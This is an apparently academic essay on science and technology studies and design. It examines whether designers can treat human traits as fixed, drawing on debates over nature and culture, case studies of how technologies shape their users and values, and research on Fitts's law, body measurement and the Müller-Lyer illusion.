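Strathern and Descola provide the evidence that the boundary between nature and culture varies, and Ingold adds that "technology" is itself a product of one way of drawing it. The most common view in STS is that nature and culture affect each other. *Developing an STS perspective on design*, a teaching outline, describes technology, culture and nature as a three-way feedback loop. Jasanoff accepts this and goes further by calling knowledge and social life inseparable. Latour denies that nature and culture are two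 domains, writing that cultures do not exist any more than nature does and that there are only "natures-cultures". Haraway is harder to place. She clearly thinks that people and machines change each other, and many readers also take her to deny that there are two domains.

None of these claims proves the others. Nature and culture could be distinct even if the boundary between them is disputed, just as two countries can both exist while people disagree about where their border runs. Mutual causation fits badly with denying that there are two domains, because two things must be distinct in some way for each to change the other. Feedback loops between nature and culture therefore do not show that only hybrids exist.

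### From different boundaries to no human nature

Peoples such as the Hagen and the Achuar draw the boundary between nature and culture differently, but this does not by itself show that the boundary is only a convention, or that there is no given human nature to design around. Those conclusions require the premise that where people classify things differently, no facts exist apart from their classifications. This premise is false of many things. Doctors in different centuries have classified fevers in incompatible ways, but their patients were ill regardless. A Hagen gardener and a Dutch engineer both need sleep, even if they disagree about what counts as wild.

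The philosopher Ian Hacking's *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) helps explain why this argument seems stronger than it is. People who call something socially constructed mean at least that it need not have existed or need not be as it is. Many add that it is bad, and some that everyone would be better off without it. Each of these claims needs its own argument. Hacking also asks whether the speaker means a thing or the idea of it. Strathern and Descola provide evidence that the idea of human nature has a local history, but this is not evidence that people's bodies and capacities have one.

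Ideas can still change the people they describe. Hacking contrasts quarks, which are unaffected by what physicists call them, with people, who may behave differently once they learn how others have classified them. The philosopher Sally Haslanger describes a similar loop. Kysela, discussing her work alongside Haraway's in a course blog, quotes her definition of a discursively constructed thing as one that is the way it is, to a substantial extent, because of what people attribute to it. Suppose a sleep app tells a user that he is a "night owl". He may start going to bed later because he thinks it suits him, and the app will then record data that confirm the label. The app has influenced his bedtime, but he still needs sleep and will probably feel tired if he has to get up at six.

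People draw the boundary between nature and culture in different places, so a design team's sense of what is natural for users may come from its members' own upbringing. This gives designers a reason to check whether users elsewhere share a trait they consider natural.

### How much tools change people

A more popular and more scientific-looking argument is that people and tools shape each other, so no human trait is independent of technology. There are many examples, because designers build assumptions about users into objects, and those objects influence how users perceive and act.

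But mutual causation does not show that every trait is equally changeable. Feedback between people and technology prevents designers from holding a trait constant only if technology affects that particular trait, the effect is large, it arrives within the period the designer cares about, and it differs between the designs being considered. The last condition is easy to overlook. If every phone on the market affected eyesight in the same way, the effect would not help a buyer choose between them, though it might be a good reason to worry about phones.

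A designer who holds a trait constant picks the design with the highest score *W*(*d*, *t*₀), where *t*₀ is the trait today. This is safe if *t*(*d*), the trait as each design would leave it, stays close to *t*₀ for every available design. It can also be safe when the trait changes, provided that the best design remains the best. For example, a designer might score two cockpit displays at 10 and 6, assuming that pilots won't change. The first display is still the better choice if the pilots' adaptation changes the scores to 9 and 7, but not if it changes them to 7 and 8. Knowing that a feedback loop exists is therefore not enough to determine whether she can safely ignore it.

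An example from STS shows that a constant can be useful even where people and machines are thoroughly entangled. Harbers (2005), in *Inside the Politics of Technology*, describes an F-16 fighter that crashed into a residential area of the Dutch town of Hengelo shortly after take-off. Investigators considered the pilot, the control tower, the maintenance crew and migrating birds. A year later, an official report attributed the crash to a small metal pin that had snapped inside the engine. Even then, people could ask whether the fault lay with those who serviced the engine, those who built it or those who designed it. Harbers concludes that people draw the line between human and technical causes afterwards, to assign blame, and that there is no existing line for investigators to find.

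Harbers also considers what it would have meant if the pilot had been at fault. Experts had warned that the instruments in such a cockpit could supply more information than a person can process. The aircraft's speed and manoeuvrability can also disorient the pilot. Harbers treats this as another case where the human and the technical are hard to separate. He is right when it comes to assigning blame, but a machine can exceed a pilot's limits only if the pilot has limits that the machine did not remove. An engineer who wanted to prevent such errors would treat those limits as roughly constant and change the cockpit.

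In *Future culture*, the philosopher Kate Soper gives a general version of this reply by distinguishing "surface" nature from "deep" nature. Surface nature is what people see around them, such as landscapes, animals and bodies, and human activity has altered much of it over centuries. Deep nature consists of the causal powers and processes that make such changes possible and limit them. Farmers transformed wheat, for example, by relying on heredity, which works the same way in a field as in a forest. Human adaptability is similar. Years of practice change a pianist's hands and brain because bodies and brains respond to practice in certain ways that piano makers did not create.

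Soper accepts a minimal human nature made up of the basic needs that people share with other animals, but otherwise stresses how many different ways people can find pleasure and fulfilment. Her view therefore doesn't support designers who take people's wants as fixed. Few would dispute that people need to move from place to place, but this need doesn't determine how fast they must travel or by what means. In rich countries, many now speak of needing a car, and others of needing to fly. The philosopher John O'Neill objected that those who believe in natural needs can accept this, since they allow that people can satisfy one need in many ways. Soper answers that the problem is choosing among those ways, because some of them will exhaust the resources they depend on.

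### If there are no separate domains

Latour denies that nature and culture are two domains, but his view still allows designers to treat some human traits as given. The objection that no part of a person is purely natural assumes that only purely natural things can be given. Latour has no reason to accept this assumption, because it belongs to the division he rejects. In his account, hybrids can be very durable. Air pumps began as expensive, leaky machines, but once makers had standardised them and laboratories everywhere had one, scientists could take the vacuum for granted. Literacy, a hybrid of eyesight, language, schools and paper, is just as durable. A designer can therefore rely on a trait without first deciding whether it is natural, cultural or both.

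Soper thinks the denial of the distinction is unstable, because people who call nature a human construction usually end up referring to something nobody constructed. Haraway writes that all we touch and therefore know, including our own bodies, is made possible for us through labour. Soper replies that labour always works on something, and that engineers and geneticists know a good deal about the causes they work with. She finds a similar problem in the philosopher Steven Vogel, who calls nature a social category and then, within a paragraph, discusses whether nature itself has value. Vogel insists that people make what they call nature because he wants them to take responsibility for it. Soper answers that this demand presupposes that something is going wrong, whatever people say about it.

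Soper also argues that Haraway needs the boundaries she wants to blur. Haraway is troubled by OncoMouse, a patented mouse engineered for breast cancer research, and asks what kinship people have with such creatures. According to Soper, the question is troubling only to someone who still distinguishes organisms from machines and humans from animals. She has a good case about organisms and machines, because torture is wrong on account of bodies' capacity to suffer, and people who stopped distinguishing bodies from machines would lose the reason for condemning it. Her case about animals is weaker, because mice also suffer, so a person can be troubled by OncoMouse without drawing a sharp line between humans and animals. Haraway could keep many particular distinctions, such as the one between beings that feel pain and beings that don't, and give up the idea that they all fall along the same boundary.

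Designers get no instructions from Soper's realism either. She says that the existence of deep nature implies very little about how people should act, so even a trait that is independent of every design does not necessarily determine what designers should do.

A different objection came from within the sociology of science. Latour complained that sociologists of the Edinburgh school, to which David Bloor belonged, explained science by social causes while treating society itself as unproblematic. In "Anti-Latour" (1999), Bloor replied that Latour had misdescribed them. He said they used society to explain people's *beliefs* about nature, not nature itself, and assumed that the natural world helps to cause those beliefs. Bloor thought that Latour blurred the difference between nature and accounts of nature, and that without this difference nobody could explain why two people who face the same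 world believe different things.

Bloor gives the example of the physicists Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft, who disagreed about whether electric charge comes in units of a single smallest size. Bloor argued that since both were dealing with the same electrons, the electrons cannot explain why their beliefs differed, so a sociologist has to look at the two men's training and methods. Latour objected that this gives things no real role, because in Bloor's account they help to cause beliefs but never affect which belief a person ends up with.

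Bloor and Latour are each right about something that matters in research on users. Bloor's distinction is indispensable because it separates what users are like from what a company believes about them. Two research teams may watch the same people struggle with a menu, and one may blame poor memory while the other blames poor labels. The teams' training may well explain why they disagree, but Latour's complaint explains why a further test is worth running. If the teams improve the labels and people stop struggling, the users' behaviour has affected which explanation survives.

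### Latour's second thoughts

In "Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?" (2004), Latour worried about how others were using arguments like his. He had spent years showing how much work and uncertainty go into a scientific fact, and now people who wanted to delay action on climate change were stressing scientific uncertainty to cast doubt on well-supported findings. He asked whether he and his colleagues had been wrong, and answered that they had meant to get closer to facts by describing everything that supports them, but had too often sounded as if they wanted to get away from facts.

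Latour also mocked critics for a habit that let them win every argument. As the encyclopaedia article *Bruno Latour* summarises it, critics treat the things they dislike as mere projections of people's beliefs, treat the sciences they approve of as solid fact, and remain ordinary realists about whatever they cherish. Someone could treat human nature just as selectively, calling the desire for privacy a social construction when it hinders a product and the desire for novelty a biological fact when it helps to sell one.

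Latour's 2004 essay changes the emphasis of his earlier work without returning to a division between nature and culture. *We Have Never Been Modern* had already argued that scientific facts are constructed and cannot be reduced to their social side. If a phone maker receives evidence that its product reduces people's sleep by an hour a night, it cannot answer by pointing out that researchers constructed the measure of sleep. It would have to show that they constructed it badly.

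## How technologies assume and shape their users

Scholars in STS agree on co-production as a general idea more than on how it works. Harbers calls it a basic article of faith in the field, but says people start to dispute it as soon as someone applies it to a concrete case. Designers need the concrete cases because they have to know how a particular lamp or computer changes its users, and whether a different one would change them differently. Several sociologists and philosophers have tried to find out by studying individual devices and the people who make and use them.

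### The user a designer imagines

The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich described, in a chapter of *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992), how designers guess the skills, tastes, motives and politics of the people who will use an object and build those guesses into it. She calls the result a *script*. Some scripts are easy to read from an object's shape. A two-handled hoe from Angola suits a woman with a child on her back, and one kind of labourer's stake is designed to require two people to drive it in.

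Her main example is a solar lighting kit for poor countries, made up of a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. A French government agency wanted to promote new energy sources and create a market for French manufacturers of solar cells. The kit's engineers worried that people would damage it by tampering, so they sealed the battery, used non-standard plugs and left out a separate switch, which would have given people a way into the circuit.

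When Akrich went to Africa to see the kits in use, she found that people had trouble fitting them to their rooms because the wires had a fixed length. They could not buy replacement tubes or batteries outside the capital, and they often could not reach the only switch, which was on the lamp. The contractor who installed the kits told them not to call a local electrician, who would know alternating current but not the kit's direct current. He would come twice a year to make repairs himself. Akrich concludes that the kit worked only for "a docile user".

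Each of the engineers' choices made sense. Direct current was cheaper, and longer wires would have wasted power. The engineers also had to satisfy the agency that donated the kits and the governments that received them, which both wanted equipment that would not fail. But the engineers assumed that users could not be trusted with the wiring, and the kit they built gave users no way to learn about it.

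Akrich says the plugs had not seemed important to her before she left Paris. She noticed them only because the real users differed from the imagined one. Her method therefore works best on products that fit their users badly, and it may miss scripts that people follow without difficulty. Designers can also overlook their own assumptions. Savolainen and Hyysalo write that developers typically recognise only explicit pictures of users, such as *personas* (profiles of invented customers), although research has found that many others influence their work.

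### Tests, manuals and warning labels

The British sociologist Steve Woolgar spent 18 months in a company that made microcomputers, mainly for schools. He worked as a project manager's assistant while the company developed a new range. In a chapter of *A Sociology of Monsters* (Law, 1991), he argues that the company was *configuring* its users, meaning that its staff defined who the users were and set limits on what they could do.

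The staff did not agree about who the users were. A technical writer asked the marketing department for a description of the target market and was amazed that it had none. Others passed around stories, including one about a school that left its computer in the box for up to four months because the teachers were too scared to unpack it. One employee argued that customers could not say what they wanted from a future machine because they knew only the features already on sale, so the company should follow the managing director's vision instead. This argument accepts, much as STS scholars do, that existing products influence what people want, but uses that as a reason to give users' opinions less weight.

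Before the launch, the company ran trials to see whether novices could use the machine and its manuals. To keep the machine secret, it did not invite members of the public. The six subjects were two night-shift workers from the factory, the head of the section that ran the trials, a technical writer, a psychologist working there temporarily, and Woolgar. A colleague had earlier scolded Woolgar for offering to play a naive user, arguing that nobody inside the company could see things as users did. During the trials, the testers often told subjects how a real user would behave. For example, they told one subject that someone who had bought the computer would know it had Windows installed.

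In one trial, the testers asked Ruth to connect a printer. She compared the instructions with the sockets on the back of the computer, could not see where the plug went, and said she must be "extremely thick". The testers eventually realised that the cable they had given her was for an earlier range and did not fit. Woolgar points out that neither the machine nor its user was settled at this stage, so a failure could be the fault of either. If the testers had not discovered their mistake, they might have recorded her failure as a limit on what novices can do.

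The company continued to shape its users after the sale through manuals and labels. It used stickers on the case and disk drives to warn customers that breaking a seal would void their warranty, and to tell those in doubt to consult the manual or call the company. The company also adapted to its users. For example, a technical writer redrew a diagram that one test subject could not understand.

Woolgar's evidence is about how the company tried to direct its users. His account of the trials cannot show whether teachers who owned the computers for several years became the users the company had imagined. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams use his paper as their main example of why researchers in the field should pay more attention to method. They want to replace single "snap shot" studies with a series of linked studies.

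### Users who depart from the script

Akrich expected some users to refuse the roles that designers give them or to invent others. *How Users Matter* (2003), a collection by Nelly Oudshoorn and Trevor Pinch, is about such users and argues that users help determine what a technology becomes. Pinch and the historian Ronald Kline had already studied how American farmers in the early twentieth century jacked up their cars, ran a belt from a rear wheel and used the engine to drive washing machines and farm equipment. Farmers had needed power before the car existed. When people rework a product, a designer may therefore learn about a need that the product did not create.

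Oudshoorn and Pinch also cover people who do not use a technology. In one chapter, Sally Wyatt divides people who do not use the internet into four groups: those who have never used it because they do not want to, those who have never used it because they cannot get access, those who chose to stop, and those who had to stop. A company's count of missing customers does not distinguish between these groups, though only some of them are evidence that the company misjudged what people want.

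Akrich describes how users in Senegal built a new social arrangement around small electric generators. The authorities gave the generators to village youth groups, which rented them out for festivities. Each generator's fuel tank showed everyone what an evening's use cost, and whoever hired the generator paid for the fuel. A solar panel has no comparable gauge. Akrich argues that replacing the generators with panels would have changed how the youth groups dealt with the rest of the village, even if the lights had been just as bright.

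Some technologies come with conditions that are harder to avoid. In the Ivory Coast, village elders had traditionally allocated land that the village owned collectively. Before extending the electricity network to a village, the authorities required a permanent division between private plots and public land. Akrich reports that villagers accepted partly because they expected better teachers and health services to follow. This large change in how people held property happened because officials made it a condition of supply, not because of the cables alone. Officials could in principle have chosen a different condition.

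Users also influence designers. *Reconfiguring the user* draws on ethnographic research into rapid application development, a way of building software with extensive user involvement. It argues that users and their organisations configure designers, and that the boundary between designer and user is fluid. A script is therefore better understood as a designer's hypothesis about users than as a description of what they will become.

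### What an ultrasound scan changes

The examples so far have mostly concerned what people do with a device. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek also considers how devices affect what people perceive. In *Materializing Morality* (2006), he uses the term *technological mediation* for the role technologies play in how people experience the world and act in it.

Verbeek draws on the American philosopher Don Ihde to explain how technologies shape perception. Ihde observed that instruments amplify some aspects of a thing and reduce others. An infrared camera hides most of what the naked eye sees in a tree but reveals whether the tree is healthy. To explain how technologies shape action, Verbeek draws on Latour, who described how a person's plans may change when combined with what a device does. For example, someone who buys a microwave oven to prepare meals quickly may end up regularly eating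 instant meals alone. Verbeek sometimes says that technologies have "intentions", but his argument depends only on the claim that a device makes some perceptions and actions easier than others.

Obstetric ultrasound is one of Verbeek's main examples. A probe sends high-frequency sound into the pregnant woman's body, and a computer turns the echoes into an image. In a 2008 paper, Verbeek argues that the image presents the fetus as an individual separate from the woman carrying it. The image can fill a screen however small the fetus is, and it leaves out most of the woman's body.

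The scan also lets medical staff measure the thickness of the nape of the fetus's neck, which helps them estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. The parents may therefore think of the fetus as a possible patient. The measurement cannot show for certain whether the fetus has the condition, so if the estimated risk is high, the parents have to decide whether to have a diagnostic test, which usually involves a needle and a small risk of miscarriage. If that test is positive, they have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Once clinics offer the scan routinely, declining it is also a decision, which earlier generations did not face.

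Verbeek notes that a prenatal scan can influence parents in opposite directions. Seeing the fetus may strengthen their attachment to it, while learning about a risk may lead them to consider an abortion. His analysis is philosophical and does not measure how often either happens, but it shows that new information and options can change what people must decide even if their values stay the same. For example, a couple may have wanted a healthy child, and been willing to love a disabled one, long before anyone offered them a scan.

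The effects also depend on choices that clinics and manufacturers make. A clinic could use ultrasound to estimate the due date without measuring the fetus's neck, or ask parents beforehand which findings they want to hear. These choices affect what parents learn and decide, so someone designing a screening programme cannot treat the parents' situation as fixed.

### The ventilator and the definition of death

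The case is harder when a technology changes the standards by which people judge it. The Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra studies *technomoral change*, in which a technology changes moral concepts or standards. The mechanical ventilator, for example, helped change how doctors and lawmakers define death.

Doctors used to declare people dead when their breathing and heartbeat had permanently stopped. A person whose brain had been destroyed stopped breathing, and the heart stopped soon afterwards for lack of oxygen. Since these failures came so close together, doctors rarely had to ask which of them was death.

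That changed with artificial ventilation. During a polio epidemic in Copenhagen in 1952, the anaesthetist Bjørn Ibsen kept patients alive by having medical students pump air into their lungs by hand. Machines later replaced the students and became common in intensive care. The heart generates its own rhythm, so it can keep beating as long as ventilation supplies it with oxygen. Hospitals therefore began to see patients who had warm skin and a pulse but no detectable brain function. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon called this state *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma".

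In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed irreversible coma as a criterion for death. Its reasons were that such patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals that needed the beds, and that outdated criteria could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplantation. In 1981 the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for American states, defined death as either the irreversible end of circulation and breathing or the irreversible end of all functions of the entire brain.

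A hospital in 1970 that wanted to know how many lives its ventilators were prolonging would first have had to choose a criterion for death. A ventilated patient with a heartbeat and a destroyed brain was alive by the older criterion but dead by the newer Harvard criterion. People had proposed the Harvard criterion largely because ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain was destroyed.

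James Bernat, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert argued in 1981 that the concept of death had not changed and had always meant the permanent end of the functioning of the organism as a whole. In their view, heartbeat and breathing had reliably shown whether a patient was alive until ventilators made it possible to sustain both after death. If they are right, doctors corrected the test for death without changing what death meant. But the neurologist Alan Shewmon has pointed out that the bodies of some patients who meet the brain criterion continue, with support, to heal wounds and fight infections, which is hard to reconcile with this view. The view also leaves out the Harvard committee's concern with hospital beds and organs. Even if the concept of death stayed the same, the rules for when doctors may switch off a ventilator changed a great deal.

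Once ventilators were in use, doctors could no longer avoid the question of whether brain death counts as death, and different societies answered it differently. Japan had the same machines but did not legally recognise brain death until 1997, and then only for people who had agreed in writing to donate their organs. New Jersey does not allow doctors to declare death by the brain criterion if doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs.

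### Google Glass and privacy

The change in the definition of death is easy to describe in hindsight, but a designer would like to notice such a change while the product can still be altered. In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become hard to change. *Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) considers a version in which the technology may also change the values people would use to assess those effects.

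Kudina and Verbeek studied how people talked about privacy in online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a small display and a camera, which Google supplied to selected testers in 2013. The device suited the study because people had begun to discuss it before it was widely used. Kudina and Verbeek found people articulating new meanings of privacy, and they describe this as a study of "morality in the making". They recommend their method as a modest way to anticipate moral change, since it relies on what people are already saying rather than on speculation about the distant future.

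Wearable cameras may change how bystanders think about privacy in public. Someone who sits in a café has always accepted that strangers will see her. If one of them may be wearing a camera, she has to consider whether she has also accepted being recorded, and whether privacy in public includes being forgotten by the people at the next table. Earlier generations rarely had to answer these questions.

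However, online discussions are weak evidence that a standard has changed. People who comment on a new gadget are not a random sample, and many may never have worn it. Someone who objects to hidden filming may also be applying an old value to a new threat, the same value that leads people to object to someone looking through a keyhole. To tell whether the standard itself had changed, researchers would need to know how similar people understood privacy before they heard of the device, and whether their later judgments about other situations also changed.

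*Glass Half Empty*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, responds to the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's worry that society was shifting from forgetting to remembering. It argues that writing, cameras and social media would have looked like the same shift, and that people's practices of forgiveness can adapt. It concludes that privacy law should lag behind technology. The essay is right that first reactions may not last, but people can adapt to a loss as well as to a harmless novelty, so an end to complaints does not show that nothing was lost. People also had little time to adapt to Google Glass, since Google stopped selling the consumer version in 2015.

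### An argument against relying on users' standards

Together, these cases suggest a problem for designers who want to serve the values that people already have:

1. A good design is one that does well by its users' standards.
2. Some technologies change those standards.
3. The old and the new standards may rank the available designs differently.
4. A standard is not correct merely because people held it before the technology arrived, or because they hold it afterwards.
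5. Therefore, in such cases, designers cannot find out which design is best merely by asking what users' standards are.

Suppose a company can make its spectacles with or without a camera. People who are used to the camera find spectacles without one pointlessly limited, while people who are used to spectacles without a camera find it intrusive. Customers will approve of whichever version the company sells, so their approval cannot be evidence that it chose well.

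The case studies support the second premise only because it is qualified by "some". Researchers chose the ventilator and Glass because moral standards seemed to be changing around them, so such cases are not a representative sample and cannot show what share of technologies changes anyone's values, or by how much. These qualitative studies are good at showing how an influence could work, and they refute the claim that technology never affects moral standards, but they seldom compare people who had a technology with similar people who did not. Experiments on preference change are better suited to measuring the size of an effect.

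The argument assumes that neither standard is correct just because it came earlier or later. A later judgment may still be better informed, as when parents come to value a scan because it led to treatment, but it may also result from habit or from having no alternative. Designers therefore need to know why a standard changed. The argument does not rule out that they could find this out and use it to choose between standards.

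### Anticipating change and designing for it

Verbeek proposes that designers try to anticipate how a product will influence perception and action, and take this into account while they can still change the design. One method is to use their imagination. He describes the Dutch design collective Eternally Yours, which wanted people to keep their possessions longer. One of its designers made a couch with a pattern stitched into the velour that becomes visible only as the fabric wears, so that age makes it more interesting. Another made a heater with ceramic shells that the owner has to arrange to direct the warmth. Verbeek expects owners to become attached to these objects, but he gives no figures on how long they kept them.

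The other method builds on *constructive technology assessment*, in which designers, users, companies and pressure groups meet to discuss a technology while it is being developed. Verbeek thinks such meetings pay too little attention to what the product will do once people use it, and he would put this on the agenda. He admits the participants will not foresee everything. Revolving doors, for example, were meant to keep out draughts, but they also kept out people in wheelchairs.

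Critics fear that this kind of design lets engineers steer people. When the Dutch philosopher Hans Achterhuis suggested that people "moralize" their surroundings, for instance by installing a water-saving showerhead rather than telling each other to take shorter showers, critics argued that this threatened freedom and put technologists in the place of elected politicians. Verbeek replies that laws limit freedom too, and that technologies influence people whether or not anyone plans it, so designers should try to make that influence good. His reply does not justify every deliberate attempt to steer people, since citizens can read and repeal a law more easily than they can examine and change the design of a shower. Verbeek partly accepts this, which is why he prefers the meetings to leaving the decision to designers.

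Anticipation helps with the Collingridge dilemma, but it only partly answers the argument about standards. Participants in a meeting might correctly predict that people will stop minding cameras in cafés. They would still have to decide whether to welcome that change, probably by the standards they hold at the time.

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, accepts that nobody can predict all such changes. In "Design for value change" (2021), he argues that designers should expect values to change during a product's life. A new value may emerge, as sustainability did for energy systems, or people may come to understand or weigh an existing value differently. He recommends products that are *adaptable* (their makers or users can alter them later), *flexible* (people can use them in different ways without altering them) or *robust* (they do well under different values).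 For example, a company that is unsure about including a camera could make it removable.

Making products adaptable is sensible when values change for reasons outside the product, as when concern about the climate changes what people expect of a power station. It works less well when the product itself changes people's values, because they may lose their reason to alter it. If wearing a camera makes people stop caring about being recorded, few owners will want to remove the camera, even though they can. Adaptability also costs money, and some products, such as dams, are difficult to make adaptable at any price.

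The ventilator proved flexible in van de Poel's sense, although its inventors had not planned for a new definition of death. Hospitals that adopted the brain criterion could keep using the same machines. They switched off the ventilator for some patients they had declared dead and left it running for others to keep their organs healthy for transplant.

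## Which human traits are stable enough to design around

The best case for fixed inputs comes from traits like the time people need to move a finger to a button. That time hardly changes, whereas moral standards can shift while people are using a product. Psychologists have measured such traits since the middle of the twentieth century, and designers have relied on them through several generations of computers.

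### How long it takes to point

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Fitts had 16 people tap back and forth between two plates with a stylus as quickly as they could. He varied the width of the plates and the distance between them. MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, recommends this version of the formula that came out of the work:

time = *a* + *b* log₂(*D*/*W* + 1)

*D* is the distance to the target and *W* is its width. The logarithm is the difficulty of the movement in bits, and researchers estimate the constants *a* and *b* from people's movements.

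Suppose *a* is 100 milliseconds, *b* is 150 milliseconds per bit, and a button is seven times as far away as it is wide. The difficulty is log₂(8), or 3 bits, so pointing takes 100 + 3 × 150 = 550 milliseconds. If the designer doubles the button's width, the difficulty falls to log₂(4.5), or about 2.17 bits, and the time falls to about 425 milliseconds. Halving the distance would save just as much, because only the ratio of distance to width matters.

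Fitts's data fit the formula well. In four of his conditions, the distance was eight times the width, and the average times were all between 357 and 392 milliseconds even though the distances ranged from 2 to 16 inches. Across all 16 conditions, the average times ranged from 180 milliseconds for wide plates close together to 731 for narrow plates far apart. When MacKenzie adjusted the widths for how accurately people had hit the plates, the formula accounted for almost 99% of the variation in these averages. Individual movement times vary more, since each average combines over 600 movements.

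The form of the law is more stable than its constants, *a* and *b*, which depend on the device. This is why researchers can use the law to compare a mouse with a trackball. It applies only to quick, aimed movements and predicts less well when people slow down to be accurate. Within those limits, a designer can work out how a change in layout will affect pointing time without running a new experiment.

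Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell tried to do something similar for the whole sequence from seeing to acting. Their *Model Human Processor*, published in *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction* (1983), treats a person as three linked processors. *Revisiting the Model Human Processor* explains why engineers wanted such a model: psychologists tend to report results from narrow experimental conditions, which are hard to apply elsewhere. Card, Moran and Newell gave each processor a typical cycle time and a range:

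- The perceptual processor, which takes in what happens, needs about 100 milliseconds (50 to 200).
- The cognitive processor, which decides what to do, needs about 70 (25 to 170).
- The motor processor, which carries out the movement, needs about 70 (30 to 100).

Pressing a key when a light comes on takes one perceptual, one cognitive and one motor cycle, which together last about 240 milliseconds but can range from 105 to 470. Designers choose the end of the range that suits the problem. To make still pictures look like movement, an animator needs at least one picture per perceptual cycle, which is ten a second for a typical viewer and twenty for the fastest, so twenty is the safer choice. The designer of an emergency stop should plan for the slowest person.

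These ranges already allow for differences between people, some of them large. *Multitasking During Simulated Car Driving* compared young and older people on a typing task, with and without simulated driving. The older participants took about 0.37 seconds longer to respond than the young ones, and driving slowed only the older group's responses. A designer who measured reaction times only among young colleagues might get a stable figure that was wrong for many drivers.

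### No average airman

*The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952) is the classic demonstration of how little we can learn about individuals from a stable average. Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at the US Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory, used body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel from a 1950 survey. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothing and counted a man as approximately average on each if he was within about three-tenths of a standard deviation of the mean, a range that included a quarter to a third of the men on most measurements. He then applied the ten measurements one after another, removing everyone who was not average.

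| Measurement | Men remaining | Men to expect if the measurements were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 0 | 0.01 |

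The last column multiplies together the shares of men who were average on each measurement taken separately, and it shows why the result is unsurprising. If roughly a quarter of people are average on each measurement and the measurements are unrelated, only about one person in 350,000 will be average on all ten. Real measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long legs, so more men remained at the middle steps than the multiplication predicts. But the relationship was too weak for any man to be average on all ten. Daniels also checked one of the last two men on 100 measurements, and only 62 fell within the middle 40% of the population.

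The result depends on how strictly one defines "average", and Daniels admitted that any definition is arbitrary. A man can still wear a jacket whose sleeves are a centimetre too long. But a designer who fits a product to the average on many dimensions at once should not assume that most people are close to all of those averages.

Daniels recommended designing for a range. A doorway as high as the average man would make about half of men stoop, while one high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch would let 95% through upright. But a range also fits fewer men as more measurements are added. If a fixed cockpit accommodates the middle 90% of men on each of ten unrelated measurements, it accommodates only about 35% of men on all ten. The figure would be higher if the measurements were related, but the cockpit would still exclude many men who are extreme on just one of them.

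Adjustable equipment avoids much of this problem, because a pilot with short legs and a long back can move the pedals and the seat separately. The manufacturer still relies on a fixed input, the spread of sizes in the population rather than the average, to determine how far the seat has to travel. A survey of airmen is a poor guide to that spread if women will also fly the aircraft.

### Do people see the same lines?

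Designers can measure differences in leg length, but if they all see a drawing the same way, they may never suspect that others see it differently. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether such differences exist, mostly using the *Müller-Lyer illusion*. The illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with ordinary arrowheads on its ends and the other with reversed arrowheads, whose fins spread out beyond the line. The line with the spreading fins looks longer.

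In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines looks longer, even after people have measured both. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took this as evidence that vision works independently of what a person knows. If he was right, and everyone saw the illusion, it would be an excellent example of a fixed input, since instructions could not remove it.

Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested whether everyone sees the Müller-Lyer illusion. In research published in full in 1966, they showed drawings of it to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups, most of them in Africa. Residents and students in Evanston, Illinois, were strongly susceptible, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa hardly seemed to see the illusion at all. Segall's team suggested that people learn to see it by growing up among carpentered objects. In a room with square corners, a line with spreading fins usually marks a far corner,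 so the visual system learns to treat such lines as distant and therefore long.

Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan made this finding famous in 2010, when they argued that psychologists had generalised about humanity from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They called the illusion a "culturally evolved by-product". McCauley and Henrich had already used the same data against Fodor in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability* (2006). They argued that childhood experience might shape how vision works even if nothing an adult learns can change it. This distinction is useful to designers because an adult's perception may be fixed for the life of any product he buys, yet differ from that of an adult who grew up elsewhere.

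Amir and Firestone argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025) that the Müller-Lyer illusion is almost certainly not a product of culture. Their most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India, aged 8 to 16, whom cataracts had blinded at birth or soon after. Surgeons replaced the clouded lens in one eye, and researchers tested the children two days later, soon after the eyepatch came off. All nine saw the illusion in every version. Henrich and colleagues objected in 2022 that the sample was tiny, the measure crude and the children's early sight uncertain. Amir and Firestone answer that if nine children guessed at random, all of them would give the answer the illusion predicts only once in 512 times. They add that people who have been blind all their lives, including some who cannot detect light, experience the same illusion by touch when they run a finger along raised lines.

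The illusion also appears in animals. Researchers trained guppies to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the fish were then shown two equal lines, they preferred the one with spreading fins at its ends. The guppies had grown up in a transparent tank of gravel and plants. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves scanned outdoor scenes with a laser to find out what produces such shapes in an image. Even in scenes with hardly any human artefacts, spreading fins tended to go with physically longer objects, so an observer does not need buildings to learn the pattern. Adding scenes with buildings made no difference.

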